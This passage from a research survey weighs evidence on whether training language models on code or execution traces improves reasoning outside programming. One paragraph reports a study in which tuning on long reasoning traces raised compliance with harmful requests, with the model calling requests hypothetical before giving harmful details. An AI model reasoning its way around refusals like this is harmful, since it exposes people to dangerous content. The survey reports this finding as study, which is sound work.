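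DeepSeek-V2.5's answers were right only about half the time. For a second dataset, CodeI/O++, Li and colleagues showed the model which answers were wrong and had it try again. In one exercise, it had to choose a target and a list so that the shortest run of neighboring numbers adding up to at least the target was four numbers long. It proposed a target of 10 and the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The function returned 3, because 3 + 4 + 5 is enough, and the model then produced another list, which worked. Second attempts fixed 16% of the wrong inputs and 11% of the wrong outputs. The CodeI/O++ response contains both attempts and the feedback. More than 40% of the final answers are still wrong, and Li and colleagues kept the wrong answers in both datasets.

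Running the program checks only the final answer. In one of the paper's sample responses, DeepSeek-V2.5 has to find an amount of money that takes exactly four coins. Its answer is correct, but its reasoning includes the false claim that making 6 from coins worth 1, 3 and 4 takes three coins, when two 3s would do. Another sample response doesn't follow the program at all, comparing a few sensible combinations of coins directly while the function tries combinations recursively. A model trained on such responses may learn to solve the problem behind a program without learning to trace the program.

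### Results outside programming

Li and colleagues tuned four base models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, first on CodeI/O and then on 1.18 million general instructions. They tuned the baseline only on the general instructions. In other versions, they replaced CodeI/O with general questions from the web (WebInstruct), worked math problems (OpenMathInstruct-2), questions and answers based on code (OpenCoder) or raw Python files.

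Across all 14 tests, CodeI/O raised the average by 1.4 to 2.4 points and beat every other set of similar size. But three of those tests also ask for the inputs or outputs of programs or programming problems. Without them, the averages look like this:

| First stage | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek Coder v2 Lite 16B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 62.3 |
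| WebInstruct | 57.3 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 63.1 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 57.3 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 63.6 |
| OpenCoder | 57.2 | 53.9 | 54.1 | 62.9 |
| Raw Python | 56.9 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 62.8 |
| CodeI/O | 59.0 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 63.2 |
| CodeI/O++ | 59.4 | 56.0 | 55.3 | 63.6 |

*Average scores on the eleven other tests, calculated from the individual results. They cover math, science, logic, reading and common sense. WebInstruct and OpenMathInstruct-2 are samples of 3.5 million pairs.*

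CodeI/O still helped all four models, by 2.1 points for Qwen and about 0.9 for each of the others. The standard error of each difference is at most about 0.6 points, so a gain of 0.9 in a single model could be luck, but all four models are less likely to have improved by chance.

CodeI/O's lead over other kinds of data is less consistent. It was clearly ahead only in the two models whose pre-training had focused on code. Llama did no better with CodeI/O than with WebInstruct, and did slightly better with OpenMathInstruct-2, whose advantage came from the two math tests that its problems imitate. Gemma also did better with OpenMathInstruct-2, but only because of one test, LiveBench. We would expect this pattern if the exercises bring out abilities from pre-training on code, but four models are too few to establish it.

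### Does the model need to see the program?

Li and colleagues also rearranged the training data for Qwen. In some versions, the model never saw the program.

| Instruction contains | Response contains | All 14 tests | Eleven non-code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first stage | | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| Question and program | Explanation | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| Program | Explanation | 57.0 | 58.4 |
| Question | Explanation | 56.8 | 58.3 |
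| Question | Program and explanation | 56.9 | 58.5 |
| Question | Program | 54.9 | 56.9 |

*The last column is calculated from the individual results.*

Training the model to write the programs, without explanations, had no effect on the non-code average. This version had far fewer examples, since each function appears only once, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Training on the questions and explanations without the programs kept about two-thirds of the non-code gain. Most of the lost third comes from GPQA, where the score was 5.8 points lower. GPQA has only 448 questions, so that difference could be due to chance.

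For these models, then, the programs were useful mainly for producing varied problems and helping DeepSeek-V2.5 explain them. This supports the view that the explanations produce the benefit. The models may still have learned transferable procedures, because an explanation can spell out a procedure as well as a program can.

The correctness of the answers seems to matter little. When Li and colleagues trained a model only on responses with correct answers, it averaged 56.5 over 14 tests, compared with 56.7 for a model trained on a random half of the data. Wrong responses may still contain mostly valid steps, and removing them also removes the hardest problems. Even so, we would expect cleaner data to help if models were learning to execute programs accurately.

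### Explanations based on real execution

CodeI/O relies on DeepSeek-V2.5 to work out what a program does. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) instead recorded the program's execution with a debugging tool, which lists each line as it runs and the new values of the variables. Qwen3-32B then turned the record into prose. A checking model found no errors in the steps of 91.5% of 200 sampled responses, compared with 73.0% for responses made by the CodeI/O method.

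They tuned Qwen3-4B on about 15,000 examples in several formats:

| Tuning data | LiveBench math | MATH500 | Average of six non-code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 | 86.4 | 58.9 |
| Programs | 33.1 | 82.4 | 50.3 |
| Raw execution records | 3.1 | 84.8 | 41.1 |
| CodeI/O method | 62.7 | 86.6 | 59.9 |
| Execution records in prose | 61.0 | 86.4 | 60.9 |

*Percentage of correct answers. The last column is calculated from the individual results.*

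Tuning on ordinary programs made this model much worse. Before tuning, it wrote long reasoning traces, averaging 8,804 tokens on LiveBench, and training it to answer with only code may have disrupted this behavior. Code tuning may therefore not improve reasoning in models that already reason at length.

After training on raw execution records, the model got only 3.1% on LiveBench math but still solved 84.8% of MATH500. It could clearly still do mathematics, so the low LiveBench score probably came from answers in the wrong format. Raw records don't reliably help with programming either. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) found that existing ways of adding execution information did not improve the fine-tuning of code models.

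The prose version gained 1.9 points over the untuned model on the non-code tests, and half of that gain came from BIG-Bench Hard alone. On LiveBench, the number of responses that hit the length limit fell from 123 to 72, so part of the gain may come from the model finishing more answers.

Chen, Li and colleagues worked on a much larger scale in *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Their dataset, TracePile, has 2.6 million step-by-step narrations of running programs. For the narrations of algorithms, they compared the intermediate values with a record of the real execution and discarded narrations that didn't match. Almost half of TracePile consists of math problems, so its gains in math are not transfer. In the four models they tuned, adding TracePile to general instruction tuning raised the average score on four tests of logic and general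 knowledge by 1.2 to 3.3 points.

TracePile raised a Qwen model's score from 68.4% to 87.6% on a puzzle in which several people swap objects and the model has to say who ends up with what. The puzzle is in plain English, but solving it requires the same skill as following variables through a program, so this is the best evidence in these studies that a specific procedure transfers from code to other tasks. The gains on three other puzzles were smaller, between 5 and 10 points.

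### Is it still format, or just longer explanations?

The format objection applies less to CodeI/O than to most code tuning. Every model that Li and colleagues compared finished with the same general instruction tuning, so all of them had the same chance to learn how to present an answer. The CodeI/O answers are also in a machine-readable notation that most of the tests don't use. Differences in format are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

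But the models also learned from millions of worked explanations by a stronger model, which might have helped even if they weren't about code. To test this, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V2.5 write new answers to the 3.5 million WebInstruct questions. Training on the new answers worked better than training on the old ones, but training on CodeI/O still worked best for both Qwen and Llama.

This is the most useful control so far, but it has two weaknesses. Li and colleagues don't report response lengths, so the CodeI/O explanations may have been longer. They also give only the average over all 14 tests, including the three on predicting inputs and outputs. On the other eleven, Llama did as well with the original WebInstruct answers as with CodeI/O, so the improved answers may well have put WebInstruct ahead on those tests.

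Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder:

| First stage | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 45.0 | 9.2 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 82.1 | 51.1 | 6.6 |
| WebInstruct | 81.3 | 49.0 | 9.1 |
| CodeI/O | 79.3 | 39.8 | 8.6 |
| TracePile | 80.8 | 50.8 | 10.8 |

Ordinary math solutions worked slightly better than TracePile on both math tests, even though TracePile's examples average roughly 7,000 tokens. TracePile did best on ZebraLogic's grid puzzles, but it beat skipping the first stage by only 1.6 points. None of these studies includes a comparison with non-code explanations of the same length written by the same model. A good comparison would use problems with checkable answers, such as train timetables or seating plans, and match the total number of tokens.

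Format can still distort results. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen model on step-by-step execution and then rewarded it for getting the variables' values right at each step. Its average on five math tests rose by 5.3 points without any math training. Almost half of that gain came from MATH, where the score rose from 55.6% to 68.2%. But on MATH500, a sample of the same problems, the model already scored over 67% before training and improved by only about 2 points, so the low starting score on MATH probably reflects how the researchers asked the questions or read the answers. Another 2 points of the average gain came from solving three more of the 30 problems on AIME.

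### From short functions to real programs

If the models learned how programs work, they should be able to follow programs people actually use. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, built a benchmark to test this. They took functions from older benchmarks and from popular Python projects, and sorted them into groups by nine measures of complexity, such as nested loops and calls to outside libraries. None of the functions from the older benchmarks fell into the complex group.

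| Models | Outputs, simple | Outputs, complex | Inputs, simple | Inputs, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 72.3 | 36.1 | 65.6 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.4 | 44.4 | 72.4 | 34.0 |
| CWM | 69.6 | 34.0 | 59.2 | 23.6 |

*Percentage of correct predictions. The ten include versions of the same model with more or less reasoning.*

CWM is the most relevant of these models because its developers trained it on records of running programs. *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains that it learns to predict the next statement that runs and the resulting values of all variables. Yet CWM's score for predicting outputs fell by 35.6 points from simple to complex programs, almost exactly the average drop. Training on execution did not make it better at handling complexity than models without that training.

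Complex programs often use objects with many fields, and a prediction counts as correct only if every field is right. This strict scoring explains a good part of the drop for inputs, where the average fell by 17 points with partial credit instead of 37. Partial credit made little difference for outputs. Models may also fail some predictions because they don't know what a library function does, which is a gap in knowledge rather than reasoning.

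Models can also predict a short program's output without following its steps correctly. *CodeReasoner* (2025) reports that a CodeI/O model with 7 billion parameters got 60% of outputs right, but only 49% of questions about the program's state during the run and 41% of questions about the path it takes. Qin and colleagues measured the share of each program's steps that their model traced correctly before its first mistake. After training, that share averaged 55.1%, while the model predicted 82.6% of outputs correctly, so it must have reached the right output despite an error in its recorded steps on at least a quarter of the problems.

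Liu and colleagues didn't test any models tuned on CodeI/O or TracePile, so it is unknown how well those models follow real programs. There is also little evidence that models improve at other reasoning because they get better at execution. In the CodeI/O experiment, Llama and the DeepSeek model gained 5.7 points on the three tests of predicting inputs and outputs, but only about 0.9 on the non-code tests. Qwen gained less on the prediction tests, 3.4 points, but more than twice as much as the other two on the non-code tests.

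## Long reasoning traces and reinforcement learning on programming problems

In most of the experiments so far, the responses in the tuning data were short, just a program and perhaps a few sentences around it. After the release of OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which write long reasoning traces before they answer, developers began to tune other models on traces from models like these. The response to a programming problem can now contain thousands of words of reasoning before the program.

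Suppose the task is to find the largest gain from buying on one day and selling on a later one, given a list of daily prices. For the prices 7, 3, 8, 2 and 5, a very short trace might go like this:

1. Subtract the lowest price from the highest, which gives 8 − 2 = 6.
2. But the 2 comes after the 8, so nobody could have made that trade.
3. Try every pair of days instead. With 100,000 prices there would be about 5 billion pairs, which is too slow.
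4. Go through the list once and remember the lowest price so far. The best gain is then 8 − 3 = 5.
5. Check a list where prices only fall. The gain should be 0, and it is.

Only then comes the program:

```python
def best_gain(prices):
    lowest = prices[0]
    best = 0
    for price in prices:
        lowest = min(lowest, price)
        best = max(best, price - lowest)
    return best
```

Because the loss weights all tokens equally, most of the training signal now comes from the trace, which is largely English prose. Such a pair still counts as code instruction data, but the program is a small part of what the model learns to write.

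### Tuning a base model on code traces

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 programming problems with traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They excluded responses longer than 16,384 tokens, trained for eight epochs, and tested the model during training.

| Training steps | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per MATH500 response |
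|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 14.7 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 37.5 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 56.5 | 10.0 | 30.3 | 44.2 | 32.0 | 19,400 |
| 40 | 89.9 | 42.0 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 16.2 | 10,000 |
| 160 | 94.2 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 5,600 |
| 640 | 95.7 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 66.9 | 4,700 |

*Scores are percentages. One pass through the data takes 80 steps. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.*

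Only LiveCodeBench resembles the training data, so the gains on the other benchmarks are transfer. Scores rose by 45.6 points on AIME and 20.7 points on GPQA Diamond, much larger gains than any from training on short code responses.

The scores fell before they rose. After 20 steps, a quarter of the first pass, the model had lost 21 points on MATH500 and its average response was almost 18 times as long. Many responses probably hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. The model seems to have learned to write long traces before it learned to finish them. At step 40, its LiveCodeBench score was less than half of what it had been before training, and its responses averaged 29,300 tokens. Judged at that step alone, training on programming problems would appear to make a model worse at programming. Ren and colleagues found the same dip when they tuned the model on math traces, in all three runs with different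 random seeds.

Format learning can explain little of the gain on AIME. The scoring program can mark an answer correct only if it can read it, so it must have been able to read at least 77.8% of the untrained model's answers on MATH500. If that share was the same on AIME, the model's accuracy among readable answers was at most $14.7/0.778$, or about 19%. Harder problems lead to longer responses, so the readable share may have been lower on AIME. But for format alone to explain a final score of 60.3%, the program would have had to fail to read more than three-quarters of the untrained model's AIME answers.

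The model got better at solving these problems, but it probably already had most of the knowledge it needed, because programming problems don't teach much of the geometry and algebra in AIME. Another result also suggests that training drew on existing knowledge. Training on about 2,500 examples with math traces, repeated eight times, raised the AIME score from 14.7% to 61.7%. That is very little data for learning competition mathematics from scratch, but it could be enough for learning to try several approaches and check the results.

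### Code or the trace?

Ren and colleagues also tuned the same model on four other datasets of about the same size:

- **Math traces:** math problems with traces and solutions by Qwen3-32B. They kept only responses with the right answer.
- **Math without traces:** the same problems and the same final step-by-step solutions, with the traces deleted.
- **Human solutions:** the same problems with short solutions written by people, some of which skip steps.
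- **Countdown traces:** traces for an arithmetic game in which the player must reach a target with a few given numbers. To make 30 from 4, 6 and 9, a trace might try 6 × 9 − 4, get 50, go back, and find 4 × 9 − 6.

| Tuning data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 37.5 |
| Code traces | 95.7 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 66.9 |
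| Math traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 | 55.1 |
| Countdown traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 43.8 |
| Math without traces | 82.4 | 17.0 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 | 40.3 |
| Human solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 | 20.4 |

*Percentage of correct answers. The paper also gives a second figure, 44.1%, for the untrained model on GPQA Diamond.*

The model trained on math traces serves as a text-tuned control for the one trained on code traces, and the code-tuned model had no general advantage over it. The math-tuned model did better on AIME and the code-tuned model did better on LiveCodeBench, while the two were almost level on MATH500. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which cover science and many other fields, are the fairest tests because neither dataset targets them. The code-tuned model scored 0.8 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 0.9 points lower on MMLU-Pro. It led by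 a larger margin, 4.8 points, on IFEval, which isn't a test of reasoning.

Deleting the traces removed nearly all of the gain on AIME. The math data raised the score by 51.3 points with traces and by 2.3 without them. The problems and final solutions were identical, so the difference must come from the traces. Their content may not be the only cause, because deleting them also removes most of the training tokens, and a model that has learned to write long traces uses far more computation on each test question.

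The arithmetic game's examples contain almost no mathematics beyond the four basic operations, yet training on them produced more than half the gain on AIME that real math problems did, and about half the gain on GPQA Diamond. Ren and colleagues conclude that what transfers is procedure, such as going back after a dead end and checking a result. This resembles the view that code teaches transferable procedures, but here the procedures come from prose about arithmetic. Procedures without knowledge were not enough for every model. InternLM2.5-20B, an older and weaker base model, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH500 with the game but reached 80.3% with math traces.

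The trace therefore seems to matter much more than the code, but Ren and colleagues didn't run the control of tuning the model on the programming problems with the traces deleted. If the programs alone raised the GPQA Diamond score by, say, 15 points, code would explain a good part of the gain. Such a result is unlikely, because math answers without traces had only a small effect. Jung and colleagues had earlier found that tuning on programs without traces made Qwen3-4B worse, but that model already wrote long traces, so their result can't replace this control.

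The comparison between code and math traces isn't perfectly matched either. Different models generated the traces, and Ren and colleagues don't mention checking whether the programs worked. The difference in models probably matters little, because math traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave results similar to those from Qwen3-32B.

Training on the human solutions made the model worse on all six tests. If the model trained on them had been the only text-tuned control, code traces would have beaten text by 24 points on GPQA Diamond, but the untuned model would have beaten text too. The same problem could affect, to a lesser degree, the experiments that used ShareGPT text as their control.

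### Smaller models and a cost in safety

Ren and colleagues used only the model with 14 billion parameters for code traces, but they gave the math traces to smaller models too. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mainly copied their length:

| Test | Score before | Score after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 58.9 | 56.2 | 1,700 | 16,800 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 7,100 | 29,900 |
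| GPQA Diamond | 14.3 | 9.4 | 3,800 | 28,200 |
| MMLU-Pro | 22.0 | 33.7 | 3,400 | 15,000 |

On one number theory problem, the small model found the right candidates early and then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens. The larger model checked each candidate once, confirmed the result in another way and answered. Ren and colleagues also compared how well the two tuned models predicted the words of 11 training responses. The larger model's advantage was greatest on words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait".

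They describe the small model's gains as marginal or negative on every test, which isn't quite right, since its MMLU-Pro score rose by 11.7 points. The pattern still matters for the dispute about code because many of the controlled studies used models of this size, and a small model might gain nothing from long code traces that would help a larger one a great deal.

Long traces also made models less safe. Ren and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge its answers. Tuning on math traces raised the share of requests it fully complied with from 20.0% to 53.7%, while tuning on the same math data without traces raised it only to 23.3%. Before tuning, the model often gave a short refusal. After tuning on traces, it tended to begin with warnings, describe the request as educational or hypothetical in its trace, and then provide the harmful details.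 Phrases of this kind appeared in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 6.3% before tuning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the traces strengthen a habit of working around obstacles, including refusals. They report no such test after tuning on code traces, but there is no obvious reason those would be safer.

### Learning from test results instead of examples

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model gets no response to imitate. It writes several programs for the same problem, and a script runs each one on a set of unit tests. A program that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. The usual algorithm, called GRPO, then compares the attempts with each other. If attempt $i$ has reward $R_i$, its advantage is

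$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

and training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Suppose that two of five programs pass. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the advantages are 1.22 for the two successes and −0.82 for the three failures. If all five pass or all five fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem.

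If a model gets better at word problems after reinforcement learning on programming problems, the improvement can't come from copying a stronger model's explanations, as it could with instruction tuning. It could still come from learning the answer format, because a program earns a reward only if the grading script can find it in the response.

Ren and colleagues ran this comparison on math problems, training the same 14-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with the same number of updates. The model reached 86.6% on MATH500 and 51.2% on GPQA Diamond, but only 19.7% on AIME, compared with 66.0% after tuning on traces. They didn't match the total computation, and a longer run might have closed part of the gap. With that number of updates, most of the gain on the hardest problems depended on imitating traces.

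### Reinforcement learning on code with a 7-billion model

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li and colleagues (a different group from the makers of CodeI/O) trained both the base model Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version on 12,000 programming problems. These are the scores on tests that don't ask for a program:

| Model | MATH500 | Countdown | AIME 2024 | Knights and knaves | ZebraLogic |
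|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.4 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base, after code training | 50.8 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 31.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 69.0 | 24.4 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| Instruction-tuned, after code training | 72.0 | 22.6 | 16.7 | 17.6 | 32.1 |

*In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, some people always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the model has to work out who is who.*

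Code training raised four of five scores for the instruction-tuned model but lowered four of five for the base model. Li and colleagues conclude that code strengthens transfer in the instruction-tuned model but may constrain reasoning in the base model.

Several of these changes are too small to support either conclusion. On AIME, the instruction-tuned model solved one more problem and the base model one fewer. The gain of 3 points on MATH500 is 15 questions out of 500, about one standard error of the difference between independent samples, and the gain on ZebraLogic is 0.6 points. The instruction-tuned model's gain of 7.4 points on knights and knaves is larger and unlikely to be luck. But the base model scored 17.9% on that test before code training, slightly more than the instruction-tuned model scored after it. Code training may have only restored an ability that the earlier instruction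 tuning had hidden.

The base model's lower scores after code training don't necessarily mean that it reasoned worse. After examining its responses, Li and colleagues suggest that the rigid structure of the code data made its output less flexible, leading to inconsistent formats from which the scoring program couldn't extract the answers. The set-up also greatly affects the starting score. Ren and colleagues got 66.7% on MATH500 from the same base model before further training, 10 points more than Li and colleagues did, and that gap is almost twice as large as the drop after code training.

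### From 0.27% to 31.24% on ZebraLogic

The base model's score on ZebraLogic's grid puzzles rose from 0.27% to 31.24% after code training. However, the instruction-tuned model scored 31.50% without any code training, which suggests that the base model learned something that models also learn from ordinary instruction tuning.

The likeliest candidate is how to give the answer. Li and colleagues asked for the reasoning and the solution in JSON, a notation with nested braces. For the puzzle about Ana, Bo and Cy in the earlier list of test items, a valid answer would look like this:

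```json
{
  "reasoning": "Ana is in house 2, so the dog is in house 1 ...",
  "solution": {
    "House 1": {"Name": "Cy"},
    "House 2": {"Name": "Ana"},
    "House 3": {"Name": "Bo"}
  }
}
```

A missing brace or a wrong field name can make an answer unreadable. Writing programs is good practice for this notation, but other training also raised the score. The base model reached 21.5% after training on math problems, 21.1% after the arithmetic game, 30.7% after knights and knaves, and 34.6% after grid puzzles similar to those in the test. Since even the arithmetic game raised the score by 20 points, code may account for very little of the jump.

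Changing the prompt template could undo the improvement. The base model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles scored 30.69% on ZebraLogic with its training template and 0.56% with another. Its knights-and-knaves score hardly changed (94.29% and 94.00%), so the new template had not stopped it from reasoning about logic in general.

A score of 31% may not require much reasoning. The scores aren't multiples of 0.1%, as they would be if each of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles were marked right or wrong, so Li and colleagues probably gave credit for each correct cell of the grid. In a puzzle with $N$ houses, a random arrangement gets $1/N$ of the cells right on average, or 25% with four houses. The base model may have gone from unreadable answers to readable ones that were only somewhat better than guesses.

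The change could be in instruction following more broadly, rather than just in format. A base model may continue the prompt with another puzzle, or discuss the clues without filling in the grid, and training that rewards complete answers would discourage both. This would make the model more useful without improving its deduction. If code training had improved deduction, the model should also have done better at knights and knaves, but its score there fell by 4 points.

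Li and colleagues also trained the base model on mixtures of domains, which shows what happens when code joins other data:

| Training data | MATH500 | Countdown | Knights and knaves | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 72.0 | 53.8 | 26.4 | 18.4 |
| Math and code | 69.6 | 62.1 | 24.0 | 26.7 |
| Puzzles | 67.6 | 10.8 | 89.3 | 34.7 |
| Puzzles and code | 60.6 | 22.3 | 75.0 | 35.3 |
| Math and puzzles | 72.8 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
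| Math, puzzles and code | 73.6 | 52.3 | 68.1 | 31.3 |

Adding code raised ZebraLogic scores every time and lowered knights and knaves scores every time, although both are logic puzzles. Scores on the other two tests rose in some mixtures and fell in others. If code improved reasoning in general, the changes should be more consistent.

Other models trained with rewards on programming problems show no consistent benefit either. *MORE* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for three of them alongside the Qwen2.5-7B base model. One scored 9 points higher than the base model on MATH500, and the other two scored about 2 points lower. Only one did better on GSM8K, and all three did worse on MMLU-Pro. The three models may not have been trained from that exact base model, so the comparison is rough.

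### Do other subjects work as well as code?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used no code at all. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples from one domain at a time and recorded its scores at the first and last steps:

| Training data | MATH500 | GPQA | Knights and knaves | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
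| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Knights and knaves | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Every kind of training data raised MATH500 scores by 18 to 26 points, and puzzles about liars raised them almost as much as math problems did. Higher math scores after reinforcement learning on code would therefore be weak evidence that code in particular helps, because training on almost anything can have the same effect.

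Yang and colleagues think the model learned a lot of mathematics in pre-training and that training on any of these domains can activate it. Some of the improvement probably comes just from the model giving answers that the scoring program can read. Ren and colleagues measured 70.8% on MATH500 for the same base model before any further training, which is higher than Yang and colleagues' score after any of these four runs. On GPQA, the model started at around 10%, and after training on math or on knights and knaves it was still below the chance level of 25%. As with Twist and colleagues' very low GPQA scores, the scoring program probably couldn't read many of the answers.

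Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on six domains, including code, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built a dataset called Guru and trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from each domain separately. Math, code and science scores improved readily after training on other domains. Scores on logic, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting how code executes) improved mainly after training on the same domain. Training on other domains raised scores on easier math tests more than on AIME.

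Both studies found that math is easy to improve with unrelated data, while performance on logic puzzles improves mostly with training on logic puzzles. Both attribute this to pre-training data, which contains plenty of mathematics but few logic puzzles. Neither gives code a special role. Cheng and colleagues report that training on other domains improved math in the same 7-billion-parameter base model that got worse at math after code training in Li and colleagues' experiment. The choice of checkpoint may partly explain this difference. Cheng and colleagues took the one with the best average over all their tests, which makes transfer look better, while Li and colleagues took a fixed one, at step 240.

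In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on code alone shortened the model's responses to programming problems, unlike tuning on traces. A reward for passing tests doesn't by itself produce the long traces that helped so much in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, at least not with 3,000 problems and a limit of 8,000 tokens.

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning adds new skills or only brings out existing ones. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

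$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If training raises $p$ from 5% to 30%, the trained model is 25 points ahead with one attempt. With 64 attempts, the lead almost disappears because the untrained model succeeds 96% of the time. More attempts wouldn't help an untrained model that could never solve the problem, so a lead that vanishes at large $k$ is a sign of elicitation.

After training on all six domains together, the 7-billion model lost its lead on AIME at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion model kept its lead. Both stayed ahead on grid puzzles, which Cheng and colleagues take as evidence of new skill. But two other 32-billion models, trained from the same base model on math, solved about 90% of MATH500 and scored only 0.5% and 1.2% on the grid puzzles, which give partial credit. Models that strong should score higher even by guessing, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of their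 answers. If the untrained model had the same trouble, the pass@k results could partly reflect a newly learned answer format.

However, answer format doesn't explain the whole pattern across domains. Logic and simulation each have their own answer format, which only training on that domain would teach. But the table questions use the same boxed answers as the math problems, and performance on them also improved little with training on other domains.

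The simulation results are the most relevant to the idea that code teaches procedures. If a model learns to follow programs' steps when it is trained to write programs that pass tests, it should get better at predicting what programs do. On the CodeI/O test, Cheng and colleagues found marginal or negligible gains from training on any other domain, including code. Small improvements might not show, because the test is hard and accepts only exact matches; even the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru got 15.6% right. But if practice in writing programs does so little to help a model predict their output, it is hard to see how the same practice would teach it to follow steps in family relations or word problems.

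## Experiments on whether instruction tuning teaches format

People often explain the gains from code tuning by saying that it teaches format, but they use "format" to mean at least three things. Suppose a model is asked how many people are on a bus with 12 rows of 4 seats when 9 are empty.

| What tuning changes | Response before | Response after |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer can read the answer | So 39 people have a seat. | So 39 people have a seat. Answer: 39 |
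| The model works step by step | 43 | 12 × 4 = 48, and 48 − 9 = 39. |
| The model uses another ability it already had, here checking | 48 − 9 = 41. | 48 − 9 = 41. But 41 + 9 = 50, so it must be 39. |

*Invented responses.*

Tuning that only makes a model's answers readable arguably doesn't improve its reasoning, because the model had already solved the problem. Tuning that gets the model to work step by step or check its answers is different, because the model now solves problems it used to get wrong. Even then, tuning may have brought out an ability the model already had rather than taught a new one. Ma and colleagues use similar language when they write that code instructions activate a model's ability to reason about code.

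Working step by step is a form of elicitation if the model could already do each step. It has its own row because it is easy to produce without tuning. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked all their tuned models to reason step by step, so this habit should explain less of the gap they found between models tuned on code and models tuned on text than it would if they had asked only for answers.

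### Evidence that tuning teaches little content

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means turning a base model into a helpful assistant. The hypothesis is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use when interacting with people. Fu and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2022.

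To test whether instruction tuning teaches format, Zhou and colleagues tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. On 300 test prompts, people judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

Most of the prompts were open-ended requests, such as planning a trip or giving advice, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning. A judge can even prefer the model that reasons worse. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K. The LIMA version answered 14.7% of GSM8K's test questions correctly, and the GSM8K version answered 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the responses using LIMA's own judging prompt,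 it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time.

One remark in *LIMA* does concern reasoning. The researchers wrote some of the responses in a uniform style, acknowledging the question before answering it. This improved performance in early experiments, and they suspected that it helped the model form a reasoning trace. If so, a change in style can also change how well a model reasons.

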